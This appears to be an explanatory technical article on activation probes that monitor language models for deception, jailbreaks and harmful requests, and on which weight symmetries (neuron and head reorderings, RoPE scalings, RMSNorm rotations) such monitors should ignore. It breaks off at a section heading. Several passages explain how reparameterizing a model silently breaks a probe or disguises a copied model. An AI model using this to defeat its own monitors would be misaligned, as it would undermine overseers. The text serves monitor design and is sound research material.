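# Which Symmetries of Language Model Internals a Learned Monitor Should Respect

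## What a monitor reads inside a language model, and what a symmetry is

A learned monitor is a small machine-learning model that takes a language model's internal states as input and outputs a warning score. Developers train these monitors to flag falsehoods, deception, harmful requests and jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training). Some of what a monitor reads depends on arbitrary choices, such as how the network's units are numbered. An engineer could renumber the units and rearrange the weights to match without changing the network's answer to any prompt, but a monitor that had learned to rely on unit 2 would then be reading a different unit. Renumbering is an example of what mathematicians call a symmetry, a change that preserves the thing of interest, which here is the network's answers.

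A designer can build a monitor that ignores such a change by construction. This may help the monitor carry over to new language models, but it may also throw away information the monitor needs. Which happens depends partly on where in the network the monitor takes its input.

### One token's path through the network

Most current language models are decoder transformers, which predict text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The computation for each token uses only that token and earlier ones. As an example, we follow the token "rain" in the prompt "Write a poem about rain" through Llama-2-7B, an open-weight model that Meta released in 2023. The model is small enough to keep the numbers manageable.

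An embedding table maps the token to a vector of 4,096 numbers. The vector passes through 32 layers, and each layer adds to it twice, once from an attention block and once from an MLP block. This running vector is the residual stream, and its value for one token at one layer is a hidden state. In *Undercurrent*, a paper on a software library that runs probes on live traffic, Khatri (2026) calls the residual stream the standard site for probing.

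The attention block moves information between tokens. It contains 32 heads that work in parallel. Each head multiplies the hidden state by three weight matrices to get a query, a key and a value, each 128 numbers long. For the token at position $n$, the head compares the query with the key of every token $m$ up to and including $n$:

$$\alpha_{n,m} = \mathrm{softmax}_m\!\left(\frac{q_n \cdot k_m}{\sqrt{128}}\right)$$

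The softmax function turns a list of numbers into positive weights that sum to one. Together, the weights for all tokens form the head's attention map, a table of how much each token draws on each earlier token. The head uses these weights to average the values, and an output matrix turns the average back into 4,096 numbers to add to the residual stream.

The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block handles each token separately, computing 11,008 neurons from the token's hidden state. Each neuron is a weighted sum put through a nonlinear function and, in Llama-2, multiplied by a second weighted sum. Another matrix combines the neurons into 4,096 numbers, which the block adds to the residual stream. After the last layer, a matrix and a softmax produce a probability for each of the 32,000 tokens that could come next.

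A monitor can take its input from any of these places, and each is a reading point.

| Reading point | What it holds for one token | Numbers per token in Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | one vector per layer | 4,096 per layer |
| MLP neurons | one activation per neuron | 11,008 per layer |
| Queries, keys and values | three vectors per head | 12,288 per layer |
| Attention maps | one weight per head for each token so far | 32 × tokens so far, per layer |
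| Output probabilities | one probability per vocabulary entry | 32,000, after the last layer only |

Hidden states form a three-way table of layers by tokens by coordinates. Frasca, Bar-Shalom and Maron (2026), in *Detecting LLM Misbehaviors from the Inside Out*, compare this table to an image, with layers and tokens as its two sides and the coordinates as colour channels. For a text of 100 tokens, Llama-2-7B fills the table with about 13 million numbers. A typical probe reads the hidden state at one layer and token, such as the last token at layer 24, and so uses 4,096 of them. Each attention weight belongs to a pair of tokens, so attention maps need a four-way table of tokens by tokens by layers by heads. Each of these axes raises its own question about symmetry, such as whether the order of the coordinates, the order of the layers or the absolute position of a token carries meaning.

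The exact point where a monitor reads the model matters. Khatri describes an easy mistake to make in vLLM, a program for serving language models to many users at once. Its Llama-type layers return the residual stream in two parts, which a later step adds together. Code that captures only the first part gets the output of the MLP block. That vector has the same length as the residual stream, so a probe would run on it without an error and produce meaningless scores.

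### Training and scoring a probe

The simplest monitor is a linear probe. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, describe the usual baseline: take a labelled dataset and train a logistic regression classifier on the activations of one layer. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, set out the procedure in detail for Google DeepMind's Gemini models. The developer collects texts with labels, 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless, runs the language model over each text and saves the hidden states at one layer near the middle. For a text with $n$ tokens and hidden states $x_1, \dots, x_n$, the probe computes

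$$s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w \cdot x_j + b, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

Here $w$ is a list of weights, one per coordinate, $b$ is a constant, and $p$ is the probability that the probe assigns to "harmful". Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ to minimize cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the probe assigns less probability to the correct label. The language model stays fixed. The probe flags a text when $p$ exceeds a threshold. Kramár and colleagues choose the threshold that minimizes a weighted mix of false alarms and misses on separate validation data, with false alarms on ordinary traffic weighted most heavily.

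Some probes need much less data. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) looks for signs that a model represents a prompt as a test, using a probe direction built from the contrast between just 16 pairs of prompts, read at the last token. In five of six models, this probe works best in the middle or later layers. In the sixth, Nemotron3-49B, it does little better than chance beyond the first few layers, so the study also averages the probe's score over all the prompt's tokens. A probe may fail because it reads the wrong layer or token.

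Researchers test a probe on examples that they kept out of training, and often report the result as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the chance that the probe scores a random bad case above a random good one. Suppose three harmful texts score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two harmless texts score 0.5 and 0.2. The harmful text scores higher in five of the six harmful–harmless pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. AUROC is convenient for comparing monitors because it does not depend on the threshold for flagging a text, but for the same reason it does not show how many false alarms a monitor will raise. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, a probe that catches every harmful request and wrongly flags 1% of the rest raises about 100 false alarms for each real case.

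Companies already rely on probes of this kind. Google DeepMind has deployed them against cyber-misuse of Gemini. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a system in which a linear probe screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a classifier that uses more compute. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as the first layer of the company's internal monitoring.

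### Symmetry in a network with three neurons

In the formula above, the second entry of $w$ always multiplies the second coordinate of the hidden state, so what the probe has learned depends on how the coordinates are numbered. A very small MLP illustrates the consequence.

The network takes two numbers as input, has three hidden neurons and produces one output. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the inputs and replaces a negative result with zero, an operation known as ReLU. The output is the sum of the neurons' values, each multiplied by an outgoing weight. For the input (3, 1):

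| | Incoming weights | Weighted sum | Value after ReLU | Outgoing weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | (1, 1) | 4 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Neuron 2 | (2, −1) | 5 | 5 | 2 | 10 |
| Neuron 3 | (−1, 1) | −2 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

The output is 4 + 10 + 0 = 14. Now swap neurons 2 and 3, moving the incoming and outgoing weights of each along with it. The hidden values become (4, 0, 5), the outgoing weights become (1, 4, 2), and the output is 4 + 0 + 10 = 14 again. The two networks agree on every other input too, because a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. (The outgoing weights do have to move. With the old ones still in place, the output would be 24.)

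Suppose a probe raises a flag when the value of neuron 2 exceeds 3. Before the swap, the value is 5, so the probe raises the flag. After the swap, the value is 0, so the probe doesn't raise it, although the network behaves identically.

The swap destroys no information, so reordering the probe's weights from (0, 1, 0) to (0, 0, 1) makes it work again. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) gives the general rule that if an invertible matrix $A$ turns each hidden state $h$ into $Ah$, replacing the probe's weights $w$ with $A^{-\top}w$ leaves every score unchanged. Such a transformation causes problems only if the probe's weights are not updated to match.

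Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, supply the formal vocabulary. Write $f(\theta, x)$ for the output of a network with weights $\theta$ on input $x$. A change $g$ of the weights is an exact symmetry when

$$f(g\cdot\theta,\, x) = f(\theta, x) \quad \text{for all } \theta \text{ and } x$$

Symmetries form groups. A group is a set of changes with a rule for combining them. Carrying out two changes in succession gives another member of the set, one member changes nothing, and every member has an inverse that undoes it. The way a chain of changes is bracketed must also not affect the result. The six ways to reorder three neurons form a finite group, while all the rotations of a vector form an infinite one.

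The orbit of an internal state is the set of all states the group can turn it into. The orbit of (4, 5, 0) contains its six orderings, including (4, 0, 5) and (0, 5, 4). All six describe the same computation in networks whose units are numbered differently.

A monitor $m$ is invariant when it gives the same output on the whole orbit, so that $m(g\cdot h) = m(h)$. The sum of the three activations, 9, is invariant to reordering, and so is the largest of them, 5. An operation is equivariant when transforming its input transforms its output in the same way, so that $m(g\cdot h) = g\cdot m(h)$. Doubling every activation is equivariant, since (4, 5, 0) becomes (8, 10, 0) and the swapped version (4, 0, 5) becomes (8, 0, 10). Designers often put equivariant steps first and an invariant one at the end. For example, *Finite Probes Suffice* (2026) describes a model for analysing other networks. The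 model starts from hidden activations, whose order depends on how the neurons are numbered, and passes them to a set encoder, a network that treats its inputs as an unordered collection, so the numbering no longer affects the result.

Invariance can discard information that a monitor needs. In the small network, the input (0.5, 4.5) gives hidden values (5, 0, 4) and an output of 21. These values are a rearrangement of (4, 5, 0), the hidden values for (3, 1), so a monitor that uses only the unordered activations must give both inputs the same score, even though they activate different neurons and produce different outputs. If neuron 2 responds to harmful requests and neuron 3 to harmless ones, the monitor cannot distinguish the harmful input from the harmless one.

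The monitor can avoid this particular loss by reading each activation together with its neuron's outgoing weight. The first input then gives the pairs (4, 1), (5, 2) and (0, 4), and the second gives (5, 1), (0, 2) and (4, 4). Renumbering the neurons leaves each collection of pairs unchanged, and a monitor can tell the two collections apart. The information lost by respecting a symmetry therefore depends on both the symmetry and what else the monitor reads.

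Whether a symmetry matters to a monitor also depends on where the monitor reads. Yao and colleagues point out that one can change the query and key weights of an attention head so that the two changes cancel. The queries and keys then differ, but the residual stream stays exactly the same. This may break a probe on the keys but does not affect one on the residual stream.

### Exact symmetries, regularities and assumptions

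Papers on monitors use the word "symmetry" for claims of different strength. An exact symmetry follows from the algebra of the network, so it holds for every input and needs no experiment to confirm it. "Approximate symmetry" can mean either a regularity that researchers have measured across separately trained models or an assumption that a designer makes because it seems useful.

Algebra shows that a network works equally well under any numbering of its neurons or heads. This symmetry is exact, but two separately trained networks are generally not renumbered copies of each other. A monitor that ignores numbering can work on both only if the networks also do similar things inside, and that similarity is a regularity that has to be measured.

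For example, *LEMON* (Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a monitor that reads attention maps, compares Llama-2-7B with Mistral-7B, which also has 32 layers of 32 heads. For each head, the paper computes a known indicator of hallucination (fabricated content) based on how attention is split between the supplied text and the model's own response. Both models showed a strong signal, but at different head positions. The correlation across the 1,024 matching positions was 0.04, practically none. *LEMON* also cites earlier evidence that attention patterns recur across models at different positions, and that linear maps can relate the hidden states of one model to those of another. These findings make transfer between models plausible but do not guarantee it for any given pair.

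Even within one network, a symmetry may hold only for some data. Zhao and colleagues define weaker symmetries that preserve the output on a particular batch of inputs or the average loss over a distribution. These are less reliable for a monitor than exact symmetries, because attacks and rare failures often lie outside ordinary data, where a change that is harmless on typical text may matter.

Four candidates for symmetry come up again and again in the design of monitors:

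| Candidate | Change to ignore | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron order | renumbering the neurons of an MLP block | exact |
| Residual basis | reordering or rotating the coordinates of the residual stream | exact for reordering; conditional for rotation; approximate between separately trained models |
| Layer order | relabelling the layers | assumed |
| Token position | shifting a signal earlier or later in the text | approximate, by assumption |

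Neuron order is the clearest case of a symmetry, and the order of attention heads within a layer is similar. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) notes that reordering the coordinates of the residual stream preserves the model's function as long as every weight matrix that reads from or writes to the stream is reordered the same way. That paper is about fingerprinting, which means identifying copied models, and a thief might use such a reordering to disguise a copy with little effort. Whether an arbitrary rotation also preserves the function exactly depends on how the model normalizes its hidden states.

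Exchanging two layers generally produces a different model, because each layer works on the output of the layers before it. Bar-Shalom and colleagues therefore call their relabelling of layers "a modeling prior, not an exact symmetry". They adopt it because a layer's index has no fixed meaning across models of different depths. For example, layer 20 is near the end of a 24-layer model but only a quarter of the way through an 80-layer one.

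Token order also carries meaning, since "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" contain the same words. Bar-Shalom and colleagues treat only a shift of all positions together as an approximate symmetry, on the grounds that absolute positions are not comparable across tokenizers and texts of different lengths. Many probes ignore the order of hidden states entirely, without any mention of symmetry. The linear probe in the Gemini work averages its score over all tokens, so shuffling a text's saved hidden states would not change the result. The hidden states may still carry traces of word order, because the language model computed them in sequence.

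## Which changes leave the model's outputs exactly the same

Most exact symmetries of a transformer arise because one weight matrix produces intermediate numbers that a later matrix uses, so an engineer can change the first matrix and reverse the change in the second. If nothing happens to the numbers in between, the change can be multiplication by any invertible matrix. If a nonlinear function, a rotation or a normalization comes in between, the change cancels only if the later matrix can still reverse it after that step.

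### Neurons in the MLP block

A plain MLP block with input $x$ computes

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{out}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{in}}\,x)$$

where the nonlinear function $\sigma$ acts on each neuron separately. Let $P$ be a permutation matrix, which reorders the entries of a vector. Replacing $W_{\text{in}}$ with $PW_{\text{in}}$ and $W_{\text{out}}$ with $W_{\text{out}}P^{-1}$ gives

$$W_{\text{out}}P^{-1}\,\sigma(PW_{\text{in}}\,x) = W_{\text{out}}P^{-1}P\,\sigma(W_{\text{in}}\,x) = W_{\text{out}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{in}}\,x)$$

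The first step works because $\sigma$ is the same function for every neuron, so reordering the neurons before applying $\sigma$ has the same effect as reordering them afterward. The swap in the three-neuron network is an example of this.

Reversing a rotation of the neurons after the nonlinear function does not cancel it, because the rotation mixes the neurons before the function acts. For example, ReLU turns the pair (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating (1, −1) by 45° first gives (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). In *Gauge Quant*, Bento and Seabra (2026) propose rotating the neurons anyway, to make models easier to compress. They can merge the reverse rotation into the outgoing weights, but the first rotation has to stay in the model as an extra multiplication, which adds 3.2–5.1% to the running time of the MLP block in Llama-2-7B.

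Zhao and colleagues list two nonlinear functions that allow another change besides reordering neurons. With ReLU, you can multiply a neuron's incoming weights by any positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number. With tanh, you can flip the sign of both the incoming and outgoing weights. GELU and SiLU, the smooth functions in most recent language models, allow neither change in a plain MLP.

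Llama-2 and many other current models use a gated MLP called SwiGLU:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{down}}\big(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\,x)\odot W_{\text{up}}\,x\big)$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Each neuron now has two sets of incoming weights, one for its gate and one for its "up" value. *Symmetry-Compatible Principle for Optimizer Design* (2026) proves that reordering still works as long as the two sets move together. The up value does not pass through the nonlinear function, and this creates an additional freedom. As *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) shows, one can multiply the up weights of each neuron by any nonzero number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number. *Neural Compression over Equivalence Classes* (2026) writes both freedoms as one rule, with $D$ a diagonal matrix of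 scale factors:

$$W_{\text{gate}}\to PW_{\text{gate}},\qquad W_{\text{up}}\to DPW_{\text{up}},\qquad W_{\text{down}}\to W_{\text{down}}P^{-1}D^{-1}$$

Suppose a neuron has a gate value of 0.5, an up value of 6 and an outgoing weight of 2. Its activation is 0.5 × 6 = 3, so it contributes 3 × 2 = 6 to the output. With a scale factor of −10, the up value becomes −60, the activation becomes −30 and the outgoing weight becomes −0.2, so the neuron still contributes 6.

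In a gated MLP, the size and sign of a neuron's activation are as arbitrary as its index. A monitor that ignores the order of the neurons but uses their raw activations is therefore not invariant to all the exact symmetries at this reading point. Pairing each activation with its outgoing weight was enough in the three-neuron network, but here it works only if the monitor multiplies the two together. The monitor could instead read the gate values, which these symmetries reorder but don't otherwise change.

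### Heads, values, queries and keys

An attention block adds up the contributions of its heads. For the token at position $n$, the output is

$$\sum_{i} W_O^{(i)}\sum_{m\le n}\alpha^{(i)}_{n,m}\,W_V^{(i)}x_m$$

where $W_V^{(i)}$ produces the values of head $i$ and $W_O^{(i)}$ is the part of the output matrix that handles that head. The order of the heads makes no difference to the sum, so an engineer can renumber the 32 heads of a Llama-2-7B layer, moving all four weight matrices of each head together. Each layer can have its own renumbering.

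We can also change the weights inside each head without changing the head's contribution. For any invertible matrix $B$, we can replace $W_V$ with $BW_V$ and $W_O$ with $W_OB^{-1}$. This changes each value from $v$ to $Bv$. Between $W_V$ and $W_O$, the head only takes a weighted average of the values, so the average is also multiplied by $B$, and the $B^{-1}$ in $W_OB^{-1}$ cancels it.

Queries and keys affect the rest of the model only through their dot product. If $A$ is invertible, replacing $W_Q$ with $AW_Q$ and $W_K$ with $A^{-\top}W_K$ gives

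$$(Aq)\cdot(A^{-\top}k) = q^\top A^\top A^{-\top}k = q\cdot k$$

Every attention weight is then the same as before. This holds for models that add position information to the input, as the original transformer did. *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers* (Tran, Vo and colleagues, 2024) proves that, in such models, two sets of attention-block weights compute the same function only if they are related by renumbering the heads, mixing queries with keys, and mixing values with outputs. The proof assumes that the products of the weight matrices have full rank and that no two heads have the same query–key product. Randomly initialized weights satisfy both conditions in practice.

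OpenAI's GPT-2 has 12 layers of 12 heads, and each head has two free 64 × 64 matrices. Together, these matrices give 1,179,648 independent directions in which the weights can move without changing the output. *Complete Characterization of Gauge Symmetries in Transformer Architectures* likewise counts over 1.1 million redundant dimensions in a model with 110 million weights. A description of a head that avoids this redundancy has to use combinations of its weights. François and Ravera (2026), in *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction*, list $W_Q^\top W_K$ and $W_OW_V$ as the two invariant products.

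### Rotary position encoding

Most recent open-weight models, including the Llama family, use rotary position encoding (RoPE), which puts a step between the weights and the dot product. In Llama-2-7B, RoPE divides the 128 coordinates of each query and key into 64 pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. Each pair turns at its own speed. Write $R_n$ for the combined rotation at position $n$. The score between a query at position $n$ and a key at position $m$ is then

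$$(R_nq)\cdot(R_mk) = q^\top R_{m-n}\,k$$

so it depends on the distance between the tokens but not on where they are in the text.

Suppose we multiply the queries by a matrix $A$ and the keys by a matrix $C$. All scores stay the same only if

$$A^\top R_\tau\,C = R_\tau\quad\text{for every distance }\tau$$

At distance zero there is no rotation, so $A^\top C = I$ and therefore $C = A^{-\top}$, as before. Putting this back into the condition gives $R_\tau C = CR_\tau$. The matrix $C$ must therefore commute with every one of the rotations. Within a single pair of coordinates, the only matrices that commute with a general rotation are rotations combined with a change of scale:

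$$\begin{pmatrix}a & -b\\ b & a\end{pmatrix}$$

$C$ also cannot mix two different pairs, because they rotate at different speeds. This leaves one angle and one scale factor for each pair. The queries rotate by the same angle as the keys and are scaled by the inverse factor.

Yao and colleagues derive this result. In *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026) prove that, under mild conditions on the weights, no other symmetries remain. In Llama-2-7B, RoPE cuts the query–key freedom of each head from 16,384 dimensions to 128. RoPE does not rotate values, so they keep all 16,384.

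### Why cosines between keys are arbitrary

The remaining scale factors are enough to change the geometry of the keys. Take a head with two pairs of coordinates, one query and two keys from the same position, so that RoPE adds no rotation between them:

| | Before | After scaling the first pair by 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Query | (2, 0, 1, 0) | (⅔, 0, 1, 0) |
| Key 1 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (3, 0, 1, 0) |
| Key 2 | (1, 0, −1, 0) | (3, 0, −1, 0) |
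| Score with key 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Score with key 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Cosine between the keys | 0 | 0.8 |

The two keys were at right angles and now point in nearly the same direction, but the scores are the same. The scores would also be unchanged at any other distance, because scaling a pair commutes with turning it. The cosine similarity between keys can therefore change while the model's outputs stay the same.

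Yao and colleagues discuss a method for which this matters. KeyDiff saves memory by deleting stored keys, choosing which ones to delete by their cosine similarity to other keys. Two models with identical outputs can therefore delete different tokens under this rule. Yao and colleagues do not dispute that KeyDiff works well, but they argue that key cosines cannot explain the computation, and they suggest a distance that could:

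$$d^2 = \mathbb{E}_q\big[(q\cdot k_1 - q\cdot k_2)^2\big]$$

This is the squared change in the score when one key replaces the other, averaged over the queries the model produces. For the single query in the table, it is (3 − 1)² = 4 both before and after the rescaling.

Yao and colleagues accept that a developer has only one set of weights, and that the geometry is a fact about those weights. But they say that anyone who attributes the geometry to something more general must show that it is stable across training runs. A probe that uses key cosines can work perfectly well on the model it was trained on, but that model's behaviour doesn't guarantee that the same cosines will appear in another model.

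The rescaling doesn't change the residual stream, so it gives no reason to distrust cosines between hidden states. Yao and colleagues conclude that anyone making a claim about geometry has to state where in the model the vectors were read, even when vectors from two places have the same number of dimensions. For example, keys and values in Llama-2-7B both have 128 numbers per head, but a value can undergo any invertible transformation, while a key can undergo only scaled rotations of its coordinate pairs.

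### Shared keys and normalized queries

Two other common features of recent models further limit which changes leave the outputs the same. In grouped-query attention, several query heads share one key head and one value head to save memory. The small bilingual models in *Does the Mixer Matter?* (2026), for example, have six query heads and two key heads, so three query heads share each key head.

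A shared key can undergo only one transformation, so all the query heads in its group must use the matching one. *Dead-Direction Conditioners* (2026) proves this for rotations in attention without RoPE, where the number of independent rotations falls from one per query head to one per group. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) finds the same for scale factors, and that multiplying a whole key by one number always commutes with RoPE. Bento and Seabra note that the heads in a group also share one rotation of the values. Grouping also restricts how heads can be renumbered. Six independent heads have 720 possible orders, but two groups of three have only 3! × 3! × 2 = 72, because heads can change places only within a group and groups can change places only as wholes.

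The models in *Does the Mixer Matter?* also use query-key normalization. Each head divides its query and its key by their root mean square and multiplies each coordinate by a learned number, called a gain, before RoPE rotates the pairs. This changes what can cancel:

- Doubling all the key weights of a head has no effect by itself, because the division removes it (apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero).
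- Stretching one pair of coordinates relative to the others changes the root mean square by a different factor for each token, so no fixed change to the query weights can compensate.
- Turning a pair leaves the root mean square alone, but the two coordinates usually have different gains. Only turns by multiples of 90° then work, with the gains changing places where needed.
- Flipping the sign of a single coordinate also leaves the root mean square alone, and flipping the sign of that coordinate's gain restores the normalized key.

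Any change to the raw keys that cancels must multiply the length of every key by the same factor, and if the change is linear, it also preserves the cosines between them. The cosines between normalized keys, however, can change without affecting the scores, because one can double a pair's gains for the keys and halve them for the queries. A monitor's developer would therefore have to know whether the monitor reads the keys before or after normalization.

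*Does the Mixer Matter?* also tests a version of RoPE that rotates only 64 of the 128 coordinates. In a head without query-key normalization, an engineer could still mix the other 64 with any invertible matrix, because RoPE doesn't rotate them before the dot product.

### The residual stream

Every block reads from the residual stream and adds to it, so a change to its coordinates requires matching changes throughout the model. Let $Q$ be an orthogonal matrix, which means a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. Such a matrix preserves lengths and satisfies $Q^\top Q = I$. To turn every hidden state $h$ into $Qh$, an engineer makes three kinds of change:

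- Each token's vector $e$ in the embedding table becomes $Qe$.
- Each matrix $W$ that reads from the stream becomes $WQ^\top$. These are the query, key, value, gate and up matrices, and the final matrix that produces the logits, the raw scores that softmax turns into output probabilities.
- Each matrix $W$ that writes to the stream becomes $QW$. These are the attention output and MLP down matrices. If they have biases, each bias $b$ becomes $Qb$.

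If we ignore normalization for a moment, a reading matrix now computes $WQ^\top Qh = Wh$, as before, so queries, keys, values and MLP neurons stay the same. A writing matrix adds $Q\Delta$ instead of $\Delta$, and $Qh + Q\Delta = Q(h+\Delta)$. This last step requires the same $Q$ at every layer. According to *Transformer models are gauge invariant* (van Nierop, 2024), using a different rotation at each layer would require extra matrices in the model's skip connections, the paths that carry the residual stream past each block.

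Normalization is what limits $Q$. In Llama-type models, each block first applies RMSNorm to its copy of the hidden state:

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h)_i = \gamma_i\,\frac{h_i}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_j h_j^2+\epsilon}}$$

Here $d$ is the number of coordinates, $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant and the $\gamma_i$ are learned gains. The denominator depends only on the length of $h$, so rotating $h$ doesn't change it. But the gains scale each coordinate separately, so they generally don't commute with rotations.

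One solution is to remove them. The next operation after RMSNorm is always multiplication by a reading matrix $W$, so an engineer can multiply each column of $W$ by the corresponding gain and set all the gains to 1. The function is the same, and so are the hidden states. RMSNorm then only divides by a number that no rotation changes, and any orthogonal $Q$ is an exact symmetry. The compression methods SliceGPT and QuaRot rely on this. (In models that use one matrix both to embed tokens and to produce logits, the engineer first has to split it into two copies, because only one of them takes in the gains.)

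If the gains stay where they are, most rotations fail. Write $\Gamma$ for the diagonal matrix of gains. After the change, the model needs new gains $\Gamma'$ such that $\Gamma'Qh = Q\Gamma h$ for every $h$, which means that

$$\Gamma' = Q\,\Gamma\,Q^\top$$

must itself be diagonal. Take two coordinates with gains (1, 2). A quarter turn sends $(x, y)$ to $(-y, x)$, and swapping the gains to (2, 1) makes everything match. For (3, 4), both routes lead to (−8, 3). With a 45° turn, the vector (3, 4) would need new gains of 5 and about 1.57, while the vector (1, 0) would need gains of 1 and 1. No single choice works for both.

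*Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (Sweeney, 2026) proves that an orthogonal change can mix two coordinates without changing the outputs only if they have equal gains in every RMSNorm that reads the stream. If no two coordinates have equal gains throughout, the only orthogonal changes that preserve the outputs are signed permutations, which reorder the coordinates and flip the signs of any of them. The gains move with their coordinates but keep their signs. In the stored gains of five public models, Sweeney found ties involving up to 345 coordinates in single layers, but no model had two coordinates with equal gains in every layer. With 4,096 coordinates, there are $2^{4096}\times 4096!$ signed permutations.

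Whether the residual stream has a rotation symmetry therefore depends on the kind of rewriting allowed. Absorbing the gains preserves the function, so someone could deliver a model with identical outputs and an arbitrarily rotated residual stream. A rewriting that keeps each gain attached to its own coordinate can produce only signed permutations. Whether trained models treat individual coordinates as special is a separate, empirical question.

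Scaling every hidden state by the same factor also leaves the outputs almost unchanged, but Sweeney's theorem does not cover it because scaling is not orthogonal. Doubling the embedding table and everything the blocks write would double every hidden state, and RMSNorm would remove the factor of two, apart from the effect of $\epsilon$. The length of a hidden state is therefore almost as arbitrary as the order of its coordinates.

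GPT-2 and other older models use LayerNorm, which allows fewer changes than RMSNorm. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the coordinates before it divides, and flipping individual signs changes the mean. The vector (1, 2, 3) has mean 2 and becomes (−1, 0, 1) after subtraction. Flipping the first sign gives (−1, 2, 3), which has mean 4/3 and becomes about (−2.33, 0.67, 1.67). No sign flips turn this into (−1, 0, 1). Sweeney shows that the only signed permutations that leave the outputs the same are plain reorderings and reorderings combined with a flip of every sign, which also requires flipping LayerNorm's own biases. Absorbing the gains and biases into the neighbouring weights allows more changes, but still fewer than with RMSNorm. Van Nierop finds that the rotations must leave fixed the direction in which all coordinates are equal, because the mean lies in that direction.

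### The symmetries at each reading point

The table below gives the results for Llama-2-7B, which has RoPE, a gated MLP and RMSNorm, but no grouped queries or query-key normalization. The last column ignores the numbering of heads and neurons. Any contribution to the residual stream also rotates with the stream's coordinates.

| Reading point | Group of exact changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
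| Residual stream | signed permutations of 4,096 coordinates, the same at every layer; all rotations and reflections if the gains are absorbed | cosines between hidden states |
| MLP neurons | in each layer, reorderings of 11,008 neurons and a nonzero scale factor for each | each activation times its outgoing weights; gate values |
| Queries and keys | in each layer, reorderings of 32 heads; in each head, a scaled rotation of each of 64 pairs | query–key scores |
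| Values | in each layer, reorderings of 32 heads; in each head, any invertible 128 × 128 matrix | each head's contribution to the residual stream |
| Attention maps | in each layer, reorderings of 32 heads | every attention weight |
| Output probabilities | none | everything |

Attention maps have the smallest symmetry group of any internal reading point, consisting only of reorderings of the heads. All the other changes preserve the query–key scores and therefore their softmax. *Complete Characterization of Gauge Symmetries in Transformer Architectures* proves that two equivalent sets of weights must have the same attention maps, up to the numbering of the heads. A monitor that reads attention maps and ignores head order therefore respects every exact symmetry of the attention block.

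An exact symmetry preserves the output probabilities by definition, but it can change the logits. Zhao and colleagues point out that adding the same number to every input of a softmax leaves the result unchanged. Adding the same vector to every row of the final matrix therefore shifts all the logits for a token by the same amount without changing the probabilities. A monitor that reads raw logits could respond to this shift, but one that reads probabilities or differences between logits would not.

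### Checking the algebra on real models

The algebra holds for every input, but code that rewrites a model may still contain mistakes, such as a forgotten bias. Sweeney's test for such mistakes is simple. It draws a random reordering of the residual coordinates, with random signs for RMSNorm models, and rewrites all the weights to match. It then runs the original and the rewritten model on the same five short prompts (or five random images, for a vision model) and records the largest difference between their logits. Sweeney ran it on seven models, and also ran two controls that should fail:

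| Model | Normalization | Rewriting | Largest logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | RMSNorm | signed permutation | 0.000128 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | RMSNorm | signed permutation | 0.000101 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | RMSNorm | signed permutation | 0.0000858 |
| T5-small | T5's variant of RMSNorm | signed permutation | 0.0000763 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | RMSNorm | signed permutation | 0.0000744 |
| BERT-base | LayerNorm | permutation | 0.0000229 |
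| ViT-B/16 | LayerNorm | permutation | 0.00000429 |
| GPT-2 (control) | LayerNorm | independent sign flips | 105.8 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B with added biases (control) | RMSNorm | signed permutation, biases left unchanged | 10.1 |

Without the controls, the small differences would be hard to interpret, because a test too weak to detect a wrong rewriting would also produce them. The GPT-2 control applies a change from outside LayerNorm's group. The TinyLlama control applies a valid change incompletely. When the biases change along with the weights, the difference becomes tiny again.

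The remaining differences come from rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Rewritings that only multiply by powers of two usually avoid these differences, because they don't change the significant digits of a binary number. *Neural Compression over Equivalence Classes* uses powers of two to make a model's stored weights more repetitive without changing the function.

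Coarser rounding can break a symmetry altogether. Bento and Seabra fine-tuned two copies of Qwen-2.5 0.5B in the same way and added learned rotations to one. At 16-bit precision, both copies had a perplexity of 9.56 (lower perplexity means the model predicts text better). Rounding the weights to 4 bits raised the perplexity to 27.69 without the rotations and 16.76 with them. Because rounding made the two equivalent models different, the rewriting and logit comparison in Sweeney's test should be done before a model is compressed.

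## Deciding whether a symmetry matters for the monitor's job

A monitor for one frozen model receives hidden states only from the weights that produced its training data, so the coordinates always have the same order and signs. Rewriting the model with an exact symmetry could produce other versions of each hidden state, but the monitor never receives them. The monitor therefore doesn't need to respect the symmetry unless someone runs it on different weights.

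### When the weights change

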